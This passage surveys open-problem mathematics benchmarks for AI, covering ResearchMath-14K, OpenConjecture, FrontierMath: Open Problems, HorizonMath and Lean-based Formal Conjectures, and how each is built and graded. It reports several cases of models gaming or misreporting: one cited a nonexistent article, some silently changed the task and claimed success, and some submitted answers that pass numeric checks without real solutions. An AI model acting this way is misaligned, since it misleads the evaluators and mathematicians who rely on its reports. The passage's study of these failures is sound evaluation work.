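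About 10% of attempts answered 3/7. All of these found the right graph, which has seven vertices, but none gave a valid argument for the second part, and one model cited an article that does not exist. These attempts still received full marks. The other attempts answered 2/5, which comes from a graph with five vertices, and often presented it as a known theorem.

The current instructions tell models to guess if they can't find a solution, and a correct guess earns full credit. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled both of its wrong answers in August as guesses, which would help a mathematician decide what to trust. But the marks do not show how many of its correct answers it could prove.

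Final-answer tests mostly exclude existence results, inequalities and many structural theorems. ArXivLean can include some of these, such as the problem about spheres in twelve dimensions, which requires a proof that infinitely many different arrangements exist, but the results must have a concise Lean statement. About half of its current items come from combinatorics, whereas the largest group in ArXivMath is geometry and topology, at 31%. LemmaBench can take existence results from any field, but its scores then depend on a fallible judge. Collections of open problems such as ResearchMath-14K can also include existence results, because these collections need no answer key.

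## Collecting open problems from the literature in bulk

Mathematicians have long published lists of unsolved problems. David Hilbert presented the most famous list at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in 1900, and his problems became benchmarks of progress in the field, as the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) recounts. Group theorists keep the Kourovka Notebook, a running collection now in its 21st edition, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of the problems Paul Erdős posed. Many workshops hold a session where participants pose questions, which someone later writes up.

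Most of these questions are much narrower than Hilbert's. One problem that Son and colleagues took from a workshop in Leiden is to prove, without assuming the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, that no rational numbers $x$ and $y$ satisfy $y^2 = -3x^6 - x^5 + 2x^4 + 2x^2 - 3x - 3$. Mathematicians can prove this if they assume the conjecture, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

Collecting open problems in bulk gives a wider range of questions than a small group of authors could write. The questions are also authentic, in that a mathematician wanted to know the answer and thought the question worth publishing. Ease of marking limits the selection less than it does in RealMath or in FrontierMath: Open Problems, to which Epoch AI admits a problem only if a computer can verify a solution. But the collected problems come without a marking rule, which a test item also needs.

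### How Son and colleagues built ResearchMath-14K

ResearchMath-14K draws on three kinds of document:

| Source | How the builders found it | Documents | Problems extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | Titles and abstracts that mention "open problems" or "unsolved" | 524 | 8,182 |
| Web pages, including MathOverflow and Wikipedia | Google search | 161 | 5,331 |
| Problem sheets and edited lists | Workshops and conference proceedings | 548 | 7,322 |
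| Total | | 1,233 | 20,835 |

The median document yielded ten problems and the longest list yielded 358.

GPT-5.5, running as an agent in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, extracted problems from one document at a time. It followed the link to the full text. If the text was behind a paywall, it looked for a free copy of the same work and gave up if a few searches didn't find one. It was not allowed to take a problem from an abstract, a search snippet or a catalogue entry that did not state the problem in full. It also skipped papers that mention open problems without posing any.

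In the remaining documents, the agent first mapped the sections, notation and numbered results. It then went through every section and collected both explicit and implied questions. For each one, it copied the relevant passage word for word, noted the page and drafted a statement of the problem meant to make sense on its own. If the document did not supply a definition the problem needed, the agent had to set the problem aside instead of guessing. It kept problems the source marked as solved and recorded that label.

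Son and colleagues noticed that some of these first versions still left out things the original paper took for granted, so they gave each one to a refining agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. The agent went back to the paper, found the closest official wording, listed what was missing and rewrote the draft. Its instructions included several reminders not to turn a narrow question into a broader one. It also searched up to ten later papers that cite or extend the source, both for background and to check whether anyone had solved the problem. The average statement grew from 290 characters to 1,192.

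The refining agent also used its search to classify each problem as open, partly solved, solved or unknown. The prompt Son and colleagues published for this agent covers only the rewriting, so other researchers would find it hard to repeat the status check.

### One record before and after

In one record, the extracted text is a single sentence: "Suppose $\operatorname{dist}(\alpha(t),\beta(t)) \to 0$ as $t \to -\infty$." A reader can tell that two moving points were very close together in the distant past, but not what space they are moving through, and the text contains no question.

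In the refined statement, the points move through a complete, simply connected Riemannian manifold, which is a smooth space with a notion of distance where every loop can be shrunk to a point. The space has no conjugate points, meaning roughly that paths leaving the same point never refocus. The curves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two distinct geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space, and each point travels at unit speed. The question is whether the distance between the points must tend to infinity as $t \to +\infty$.

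The hyperbolic plane, a standard example of such a space, shows what the question is about. In the usual half-plane model, take $\alpha(t) = (0, e^{-t})$ and $\beta(t) = (1, e^{-t})$. The hyperbolic distance between them is

$$\operatorname{dist}(\alpha(t),\beta(t)) = 2\operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{t}\right),$$

which tends to 0 in the past and to infinity in the future. The open problem is whether every space of this kind behaves in the same way.

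Leaving one word out of such a statement can make the problem trivial. If the agent had left out "distinct", a model could have compared a geodesic with itself. The distance would then be 0 at all times, which satisfies the assumption and violates the conclusion, so the answer would be "no".

### Removing duplicates

Different documents often pose the same problem. To find repeats, Son and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar texts are. They compared every pair of problems twice, once by the extracted text and once by the rewritten statement. If either similarity was above 0.9, they removed one of the two problems, preferably the one that came from a Google search. This removed 6,779 problems, almost a third of the total, and left 14,056.

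The cut-off is high because different questions from the same paper can look alike when they share a lot of background. For example, two problems in the collection have a similarity of 0.8997. Both concern a convex body that fits inside a larger one in every orientation, and the property that one can always slide and turn the smaller body from any position inside the larger one to any other. One problem asks whether some three-dimensional body lacks this property. The other asks whether, in some dimension from three upwards, any body other than a line segment or a ball has it.

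These two questions require opposite kinds of example but were almost treated as duplicates, so some of the discarded problems were probably distinct too. Losing them matters little in a set of this size. In a test, missing a duplicate is worse than discarding a distinct problem, because a model gets credit twice for one solution.

In the final set, 59% of the problems are labeled "open" and 15% "partly solved". Analysis, which here includes differential equations and dynamical systems, is the largest field at 22.7%. Mathematical physics, combinatorics, and geometry and topology each account for 13% to 14%. A few hundred problems are outside mathematics, including some on the origin of language and on which stars become supernovae.

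### Using a training set as a test

Son and colleagues built ResearchMath-14K to train models, because the builders of existing research-level sets had reserved theirs for testing. The collection is public under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, and includes about 220,000 attempts at the problems by two open-weight models. Most of these attempts are probably wrong. Two LLM judges each assessed a sample of 1,000 and rated 3.7% and 4.3% as correct.

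Three small models trained on 77,000 of the attempts still gained an average of 2.1 percentage points on graduate- and research-level tests. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gain, since Son and colleagues found no 14-word sequence that appeared in both the tests and the collection.

Anyone using ResearchMath-14K as a test should therefore ask whether a model's developers trained on it. Even if a problem has no known solution, the model may have seen its exact wording together with a confident wrong argument. For the 1,171 problems labelled "solved", the solution may be in the training data. A tester could start from the 8,313 problems labelled "open", recheck their status and decide how to grade answers to each one. The problem statements also need checking, because expert reviewers reported defects in a few of them and Son and colleagues did not correct these in the released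 set.

Models sometimes recognise that a problem is open and do not attempt it. Son and colleagues read 100 of the responses and found that in 25 the model had not tried to solve the given problem. In 21 of these it listed some references and declared the problem open, and in the other four it changed the task without saying so and claimed to have solved it. They then wrote a prompt that required the model to work on the original problem and identify any step it could not complete. On 500 problems, this prompt reduced the share of non-attempts from 22% to zero. A low score on a collection like this may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

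### Conjectures from new papers

Searching for documents that advertise open problems misses conjectures in ordinary research papers. OpenConjecture, the dataset built by Jenne and colleagues, covers some of these. A program goes through new mathematics papers on arXiv and extracts the passages set out as conjectures. GPT-5 Mini then classifies each conjecture by whether the authors are posing it themselves, since some are stated only as background or because the paper proves them. The dataset first appeared in March 2026 and has a new edition every week.

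For their own experiment, Jenne and colleagues used the edition of 21 June, which had 3,030 conjectures from 1,675 papers. They removed 769 from papers whose main subject was not mathematics, leaving 2,261. Because many of MathArena's early questions had been answerable from cited work, they also had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, recheck the labels. It rejected another 337 conjectures, or 15%, leaving 1,924. The weekly editions depend on the weaker model's labels, which were evidently not reliable enough on their own.

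OpenConjecture contains recent conjectures and shows what mathematicians are currently willing to conjecture in print. It does not include questions that an author introduces as a "problem" or a "question", or mentions in passing. Jenne and colleagues gave models one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

### Older lists and databases

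*OpenFrontiers* compiles problems from existing collections. It registers 71 sources and takes 12,151 records from 62 of them. Of these records, 93% are in mathematics. Each record contains the problem statement, source, licence and references in a common format. *OpenFrontiers* keeps duplicates to preserve the problems as posed. It does not check whether each problem is open, but records the status given in the source on a particular date. 46% of the records are "unassessed", mostly because the source gives no current status.

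Although 62 collections contributed, three of them supplied 85% of the records:

- TheoremDB supplied 3,909. According to TheoremDB's *A public workspace for machine mathematics*, the site is meant to stop AI agents from repeating each other's work. Each problem has a file that records what people or models have proved, which approaches failed and the code behind any computation.
- The American Institute of Mathematics, which hosts research workshops, supplied 3,470 from its problem lists. Nearly all of these are unassessed.
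- ICM Conjectures supplied 2,898. Ju, Dong and Bérczi announced this collection of open conjectures from the congress proceedings in August 2026.

Some problems in TheoremDB are not the kind that mathematicians pose in papers. One is to find the exact number of ways to choose the initially occupied squares on an 8-by-8 board so that the whole board fills, given that an empty square becomes occupied once at least two of its neighbours are. This is a finite calculation for one board size, closer to a computing challenge than to a conjecture from the congress proceedings. Since TheoremDB accounts for almost a third of the corpus, the size of *OpenFrontiers* is not a good measure of how many questions mathematicians have left open.

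*UnsolvedMath*, released by Przemek Chojecki in January 2026, is smaller and concentrates on famous lists. It contains 1,146 problems from nine lists, including Hilbert's, Landau's and Smale's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Erdős problems make up 55% of the set. An accompanying paper presents the collection as a reasoning benchmark, whereas Son and colleagues intended theirs for training.

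Question-and-answer websites are another source. Stanford's *UQ* has 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange network, which includes MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. One is whether a four-dimensional spacecraft with a single fixed thruster can reach every rotational velocity. The person who posted it had already tried another site and offered four bounties, which brought upvotes but no answer. The lack of an answer is weaker evidence of difficulty than specialists' failure to prove a conjecture, since perhaps nobody with the right knowledge saw the question.

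### Choices that affect a test

| Collection | Problems | Source | Wording | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchMath-14K | 14,056 | Papers, web pages, problem sheets | Rewritten to stand alone | Single release |
| OpenConjecture | 1,924 after filtering | New arXiv papers | As printed in the paper | Weekly |
| *OpenFrontiers* corpus | 12,151 | 62 existing collections | Mostly excerpts and summaries | Snapshot of 10 October 2026 |
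| *UnsolvedMath* | 1,146 | Nine well-known lists | Statement with background notes | Version of 24 January 2026 |

The most consequential choice is whether to rewrite the problems. A rewritten problem can be given directly to a model, but any rewrite can change the meaning. An unaltered statement keeps the author's words but, like the sentence about geodesics, may be useless without the paper. When Jenne and colleagues tested models on OpenConjecture, they had to supply either the whole paper or the definitions needed to understand the conjecture.

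*OpenFrontiers* describes its statements as verbatim, but only 12% of its records contain the full source text. According to its notes on reuse, the Erdős problems and the Millennium Prize Problems are paraphrased, and the entries from several survey articles are brief summaries. Its statements average 65 words, compared with roughly 200 in ResearchMath-14K. A two-person check of 118 open-problem papers from the Conference on Learning Theory yielded only 30 records for the corpus, which suggests that careful copying takes a lot of work.

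Licences help explain the paraphrasing, because permission to read a paper does not always include permission to republish its text. *OpenFrontiers* attaches a reuse note to each record, and for some sources, including the Kourovka Notebook, it stores references but not problem statements. Son and colleagues instead report discarding any document behind a paywall or under a restrictive licence, and they released everything else under a single licence. This makes their collection easier to reuse, but it leaves out problems that appear only in restricted books and journals.

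A fixed set keeps scores comparable from year to year, but it goes out of date. The sample problem on the Hugging Face page for *UnsolvedMath* is the first Erdős problem, which asks whether $N$ must be at least a constant times $2^n$ if all the subsets of a set of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ have different sums. *OpenFrontiers* lists this problem among those resolved in 2026. A collection with weekly updates can replace solved problems, but a score on it means little unless the tester names the edition.

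The collections also overlap. *UnsolvedMath* takes 632 Erdős problems from Bloom's website, and *OpenFrontiers* takes 634. *Formal Conjectures* draws on the same website, the Kourovka Notebook, Wikipedia and a list by the mathematician Ben Green. A model that does well on several of these sets may have solved many of the same problems each time, so the results are not independent.

No collection represents mathematics as a whole. Number theory makes up 6% of ResearchMath-14K, 24% of the *OpenFrontiers* corpus and 43% of *UnsolvedMath*, which contains many Erdős problems. Most of the conjectures in OpenConjecture are in combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, although mathematicians post more papers on differential equations, optimisation, numerical analysis and probability than on number theory or algebraic geometry. Mathematicians in some fields evidently state formal conjectures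 more often than those in others. Jenne and colleagues chose not to correct for this because they wanted their sample to reflect the papers that contain conjectures. A benchmark builder who wants an overall score has to decide how much each field should count, since a model that is strong in number theory would score higher on *UnsolvedMath* than on ResearchMath-14K even if the problems in each field were equally hard.

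## Selected open problems whose solutions a program can check

A builder can avoid the marking problem of bulk collections by keeping only problems whose solutions a program can check. This works because some objects are very hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knew one with 668 rows until August 2026. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to search, but a program can check a finished grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

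Two benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath, rely mainly on this gap between finding and checking. Wang, Motwani and colleagues released HorizonMath with all its checking programs (*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026).

### A polynomial with Galois group M23

A polynomial of degree 23 has 23 complex roots. Its Galois group consists of the rearrangements of the roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them with rational coefficients. For almost every such polynomial with integer coefficients, the group contains all $23!$ rearrangements, or about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$. The Mathieu group $M_{23}$ contains only 10,200,960 of them. It was the last of the 26 sporadic groups (the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family) not known to be the Galois group of a polynomial with integer coefficients.

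The prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with Galois group $M_{23}$ and coefficients of fewer than 100 digits. The model submits one line of text in the syntax of Magma, a computer algebra system that can compute Galois groups. It doesn't have to prove anything or explain how it found the polynomial. Most wrong guesses are easy to reject. For example, if a polynomial splits modulo some prime into irreducible factors of degrees 22 and 1, its group contains a permutation of order 22, and $M_{23}$ has none. A warm-up question asks for a polynomial with the related group $M_{22}$. Mathematicians have long known such polynomials.

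Six mathematicians solved the full problem in August 2026, in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). One of the polynomials they give begins $x^{23} + 46x^{21} - 598x^{20}$, and none of its coefficients has more than 11 digits. The standard method works when a certain count of geometric objects attached to the group equals 1. For $M_{23}$ the smallest positive count is 7, and one would expect those seven objects to need coefficients from a number field larger than the rationals. Huang and colleagues computed them anyway and found that one could be defined over the rationals, but they have no conceptual explanation for this. They did much of the computation with approximate decimals and without controlling the errors, which did no harm because they could certify the final polynomial in Magma regardless of how they had found it.

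### How FrontierMath: Open Problems works

Epoch AI released a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded the set to 50 on 31 July. Mathematicians propose problems from their own research. Each problem has a write-up on its significance and difficulty, an exact prompt and its own checking program. Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, form an editorial board that reviews the proposals. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter:

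- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard.
- **Major advance:** a typical researcher in a field as broad as number theory would take note.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it.

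The warm-up questions help separate failures caused by an open problem's difficulty from failures to understand the instructions or the subject. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think generally solved the warm-ups, so they understood both. They showed little promise on the open problems, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying. The warm-ups also test the checking programs, which have no other correct answers to run on. By July, Epoch AI was running each model four times per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run and access to Python, a command line and web search.

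Anyone can read the prompts, but Epoch AI charges for access to the checking programs, mostly to cover what it pays mathematicians. Buyers have to report any answer that passes, and they share the right to publish it with Epoch AI and the contributor. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. It owned the core of the original FrontierMath but does not own this benchmark. Wang and colleagues object that outsiders can't check a solution without paying. This matters little for $M_{23}$, because anyone with Magma can check a solution, but it matters more for problems with complicated tests, which outsiders also can't inspect for mistakes.

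Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so different models face different sets over time and none receives a percentage score.

### Which problems AI has solved

The first AI solution came in March 2026, to a problem in the lowest tier. Will Brian had contributed the problem, which was about constructing large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that he and Paul Larson posed it in a 2019 paper and failed to solve it then or in several later attempts. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, guided by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with prompts they had developed on Erdős-type problems. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication.

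On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The conjecture dates from 2019, so it could not have met the ten-year requirement either. In March Epoch AI had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution, because no solution would have deserved its own paper. Both decisions may be right, but the benchmark is supposed to use problems whose importance was settled before anyone solved them, and here Epoch AI lowered its assessment afterwards.

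The Hadamard matrix with 668 rows came next, in August. Levent Alpöge announced it on X, together with matrices for every other unresolved order up to 2,000, and credited two other people and Claude (Nechita, 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*). Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, and will revise this if the humans turn out to have contributed much of the core mathematics.

The $M_{23}$ problem, which Epoch AI rated a major advance, was harder to classify as solved by humans or by AI. Huang and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses and devise computational strategies. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human, because one author had called it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's and another had said that some of the most important decisions were human judgements. On 16 September, Epoch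 AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve on its own. It relabelled several problems and suggested treating them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The attribution still depends on what the solvers report, because a program can check the polynomial but not who contributed the ideas.

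### HorizonMath's three kinds of problem

The current version of HorizonMath has 113 problems, up from the 101 that Adamczewski counted. AI agents searched the web for candidates and experts narrowed down the list, which cost much less than commissioning each problem. Ten of the problems have known solutions and serve for calibration. The rest are of three kinds:

| Kind | Example | An answer passes if |
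|---|---|---|
| Closed form | An exact expression for an integral whose value is about 1.77425 | It agrees with the computed value to 20 digits, or to as many as are reliable, and uses no forbidden method |
| Better bound | Seven increasing rows of six whole numbers, each starting at 0, with all differences within rows distinct | Its largest number is below 112, the published record |
| New object | Three 10-by-10 Latin squares, every two of them orthogonal | It has all the required properties |

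In a 10-by-10 Latin square, each of ten digits appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once.

Closed-form problems need a second check. A model could submit code that evaluates the integral numerically, and the result would match to 20 digits without anyone having learned anything. Wang and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, read each submission. It rejects numerical integration, infinite series, stored decimals and expressions that look fitted to the digits, such as $\sqrt{30261}/26$. The prompt also gives the model at most five significant figures, which makes fitting harder. GPT-5.4 Pro found a genuine closed form for the integral in the table:

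$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. It agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

The scores depend heavily on this filter. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, solved 10 problems (9%). Another 50 of its answers passed the numerical test but not the judge, and counting them would have raised its score to 53%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may sometimes accept a loophole or reject a valid but unusual answer. Because the judge rejected so many answers, even a modest error rate would change the score noticeably.

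GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting and without Codex, solved the most problems, 13 of 113. Seven were among the ten calibration problems, and six had been open, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved. Experts confirmed all six solutions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models did not solve any open problems.

### Answers that pass without settling the question

For many problems, mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number $n$, which no program can test case by case. One of Epoch AI's Ramsey problems concerns book graphs, which are made of triangles that all share one edge. The task is to construct a network on $4n - 2$ points that doesn't contain one given book and whose complement, which links exactly the pairs that the network doesn't, doesn't contain another. For such general problems, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it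 on values of $n$ for which nobody knows a construction and a search would take too long. An algorithm that passes probably works for every $n$, but the test doesn't prove it. Epoch AI accepts such "strong numerical evidence" because insisting on proof would exclude many good problems. Closed forms that pass HorizonMath's checks are also probably right but unproven.

In some fields, even a provably correct answer may be worthless. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems in which the task is to find a rule that explains the coefficients of a family of polynomials. A solved example uses the polynomial $1 + 2q + q^2 + q^3$ and the five staircase paths across a 3-by-3 grid that never go below the diagonal. The rule must give one path the value 0, two paths the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. Counting the whole squares between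 each path and the diagonal does this, and also works for larger grids. But a program could instead assign the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 to the five paths in any order. By reading the required values off the polynomial, it could do the same for every grid size and pass every numerical test without explaining the coefficients.

Experts told Cainelli and colleagues that no formal criterion separates a meaningful rule from an arbitrary one, although mathematicians usually recognise the difference when they see the definition. Solutions that pass the checking program therefore go to an LLM judge, which looks for arbitrary assignments, and an expert has to review whatever remains.

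An answer may also be new and correct but take little mathematical insight. In HorizonMath's Kakeya problem, the task is to slide 128 thin triangles with different slopes so that they overlap as much as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the total area they cover from 0.1148 to 0.1091, beating a record set by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its submission was a program that started from five arrangements and repeatedly adjusted them slightly. Wang and colleagues had meant to exclude problems that yield to standard numerical optimisation, but they seem to have missed this one. In January, Epoch AI had published a list of caveats that might apply to future AI solutions, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later. One covers this kind of case, where a company could solve a problem by running a search on a supercomputer for a month. Another covers solutions that rest largely on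 an existing result the contributor did not know about.

### Faulty programs and objects that may not exist

The same list included a warning that a checking program might accept an answer that falls short of what the contributor intended. On 31 July Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their programs would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities, and the other, which Epoch AI had rated a breakthrough, asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. Adamczewski, who also works at Epoch AI, cites these withdrawals in *OEIS Open* as evidence that custom programs are prone to error.

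A mathematician confirms each solution before Epoch AI adds it to the published count, and will probably catch any that the program wrongly accepted. A wrongly rejected answer looks like any other failure, so nobody has a reason to read it. The warm-ups and code reviews reduce this risk somewhat, but a program can handle the known cases correctly and still reject a correct solution of an unexpected kind.

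A problem may have no solution even if the program that checks answers is sound. A program can confirm that three Latin squares are orthogonal, but if no such triple exists, no answer can pass. The rows of whole numbers in the table may be another example. Each row of six numbers has 15 differences, and the 105 differences across all seven rows must be distinct and positive, so the largest number must be at least 105. A model therefore has to find a set whose largest number is between 105 and 111, and such a set may not exist. A solution may also exist but be too large to check, which is why Epoch AI withdrew a problem that asked for a counterexample in algebraic combinatorics.

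Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that 10–40% of its 50 problems have no solution that could pass. Epoch AI excludes problems that require an object mathematicians generally believe doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but includes some on which they have no settled view. For $M_{23}$, the estimated chance that a solution existed was 95–99%. For other problems, contributors often gave 50–80%, below the 80% that Epoch AI had aimed for at launch.

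Epoch AI replies that solving one problem means the same no matter how many of the others are impossible, and that failing every problem in a tier is probably informative too. It recommends concluding, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major ones. If someone proves that the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, Epoch AI will accept the proof once mathematicians do, and will credit AI if AI did most of the work.

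### How much of mathematics fits this format

Adamczewski's broadest objection is that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so a solver has no object to submit for checking. A program could recognise a nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function off the critical line, but not an argument that there are none. Epoch AI concedes the point. It would have preferred a random sample of all unsolved problems, and its set leans towards combinatorics and number theory.

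The restriction is a little looser than it sounds, because a finite object can sometimes establish a general theorem. The diagonal Ramsey number $R(k,k)$ is the smallest number of people that guarantees either $k$ mutual acquaintances or $k$ mutual strangers. In 2024, four mathematicians proved that any functions satisfying certain inequalities give an upper bound of the form $c^{k+o(k)}$, and they obtained $c \approx 3.7992$. A HorizonMath problem is to find functions that give a smaller $c$. GPT-5.4 Pro supplied functions that lower it to about 3.6961, and the program checked the inequalities. This check establishes the new bound only because the mathematicians had already proved that such functions give one.

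Epoch AI chose custom programs over Lean partly because Lean still lacked the definitions needed in many fields, and because it wanted to test mathematics separately from writing formal proofs. It also warned in January that AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem a program can check. If so, these benchmarks would make AI look better at the rest of mathematics than it is, and adding more problems of the same kind would not correct the bias.

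## Open problems stated in a proof assistant

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) has an entry for the numbers whose prime divisors all end in the same digit. In 2025 A. Chironov conjectured that 150 of these numbers, all greater than 1, form an arithmetic progression (a list with the same gap between neighbours) with a gap of at most 2,025. A program could easily check a proposed progression, but no such progression exists, so no answer could pass.

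In Lean, a model can submit a disproof instead of a proof. Adamczewski reports a disproof that cost $4. It shows that any arithmetic progression of 150 terms with a gap of at most 2,025 contains a term whose prime divisors don't all end in the same digit. Let $d$ be the gap, and let $p$ and $q$ be primes that end in different digits and whose product is at most 150. If neither divides $d$, then one of the 150 terms is a multiple of $pq$, and so has prime divisors with different last digits. To avoid this, $d$ must be divisible by at least one prime in every such pair. For a gap of at most 2,025, this forces $d$ to be a multiple of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and also of 11 or 13. The smallest such number is 2,310, which is over the limit.

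Benchmarks that state their problems in Lean accept a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so a model can still solve a problem whose conjecture is false. Adamczewski and Bloom give two more reasons for using Lean. First, the solution doesn't have to be an object that a program can test, so any conjecture that someone can state in Lean is eligible. Second, a proof that Lean accepts settles the statement, whereas a closed form that matches 20 digits is only very likely to be right. A few conjectures may be independent of Lean's axioms. No model could solve these, because neither the conjecture nor its negation has a proof.

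### Reading a Lean statement

Euler's function $\varphi(n)$ counts the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ that have no factor in common with $n$ except 1. For example, $\varphi(15) = \varphi(16) = 8$. One of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* is that $\varphi(n) = \varphi(n+1)$ for infinitely many $n$. In the layout of *Formal Conjectures*, it could look like this:

```
/-- There are infinitely many n with φ(n) = φ(n + 1). -/
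@[category research open, AMS 11]
theorem erdos_1003 :
    {n : ℕ | Nat.totient n = Nat.totient (n + 1)}.Infinite := by
  sorry
```

The first line is a comment for human readers. The second labels the statement as an open research problem in number theory, which is subject 11 in the American Mathematical Society's classification. The third names the theorem. The fourth is the conjecture that the set of natural numbers $n$ for which the two values are equal is infinite. `Nat.totient` is Mathlib's name for $\varphi$. A proof would normally follow the word `by`, and `sorry` is a placeholder that lets the file compile without one.

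A model can prove the conjecture by replacing `sorry` with a proof, or disprove it by proving the negation, that only finitely many such $n$ exist.

Some problems require a value instead of a yes or no, and *Formal Conjectures* gives these a second placeholder for the answer. Lean can check that an answer is correct but not that it is informative. If a problem requires the smallest $n$ with some property, a model could answer "the smallest $n$ with this property" and prove that correct, so a person still has to read the answer.

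Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each value.

### The Formal Conjectures repository

Google DeepMind released *Formal Conjectures* in May 2025 and maintains it with many outside contributors. It had grown to 7,559 statements by autumn 2026:

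| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 | 3,424 |
| OEIS | 190 | 155 | 1,455 | 1,800 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 | 879 |
| Papers and preprints | 133 | 224 | 243 | 600 |
| Ben Green's list | 98 | 146 | 40 | 284 |
| Other sources | 108 | 178 | 286 | 572 |
| Total | 1,642 | 2,923 | 2,994 | 7,559 |

There are fewer problems than statements, because contributors often state several parts, variants and special cases of one problem. For example, they can state the conjecture that a Hadamard matrix with $4k$ rows exists for every $k$ alongside the known cases up to $k = 166$ and the case $k = 167$, which was open until August 2026.

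Most of the supporting statements are sanity checks. If a conjecture is about powerful numbers, which are divisible by the square of each of their prime factors, a contributor has to define them in Lean and can then prove that 8 is powerful and 6 is not. If one of these proofs fails, the definition is probably wrong. The repository has 2,144 such checks, and 98% of them have proofs. Another 608 statements develop the basic theory of new definitions.

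Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution. The maintainers also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on new statements, since a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often exposes a misformalisation. They have corrected 291 misformalisations so far.

Reviewing a problem's statement before anyone solves it makes it easier to tell what a new proof has established. Lean proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed the Jacobian counterexample and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI used the repository's statement, with only technical changes, for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

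Because the repository keeps changing, the maintainers also froze a set of 100 open statements for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Google DeepMind's proof systems solved none of them on modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, three of them because someone found a solution in the literature.

### AlphaProof Nexus

One of those two systems, AlphaProof Nexus, had more success on a larger set. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on OEIS conjectures and Erdős problems.

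In the basic version of the system, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a note on what it learned and starts the next session from the same file. The full version also sends gaps in a proof to AlphaProof and keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by how promising they look, and the system mostly builds on the highest-ranked ones.

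For the OEIS test, Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures. They asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not trivial, not famous and suitable for automated proof, and they excluded eight for technical reasons. Gemini translated the remaining 492 into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures (9%) that, according to a manual review, were correctly formalised and previously unproved.

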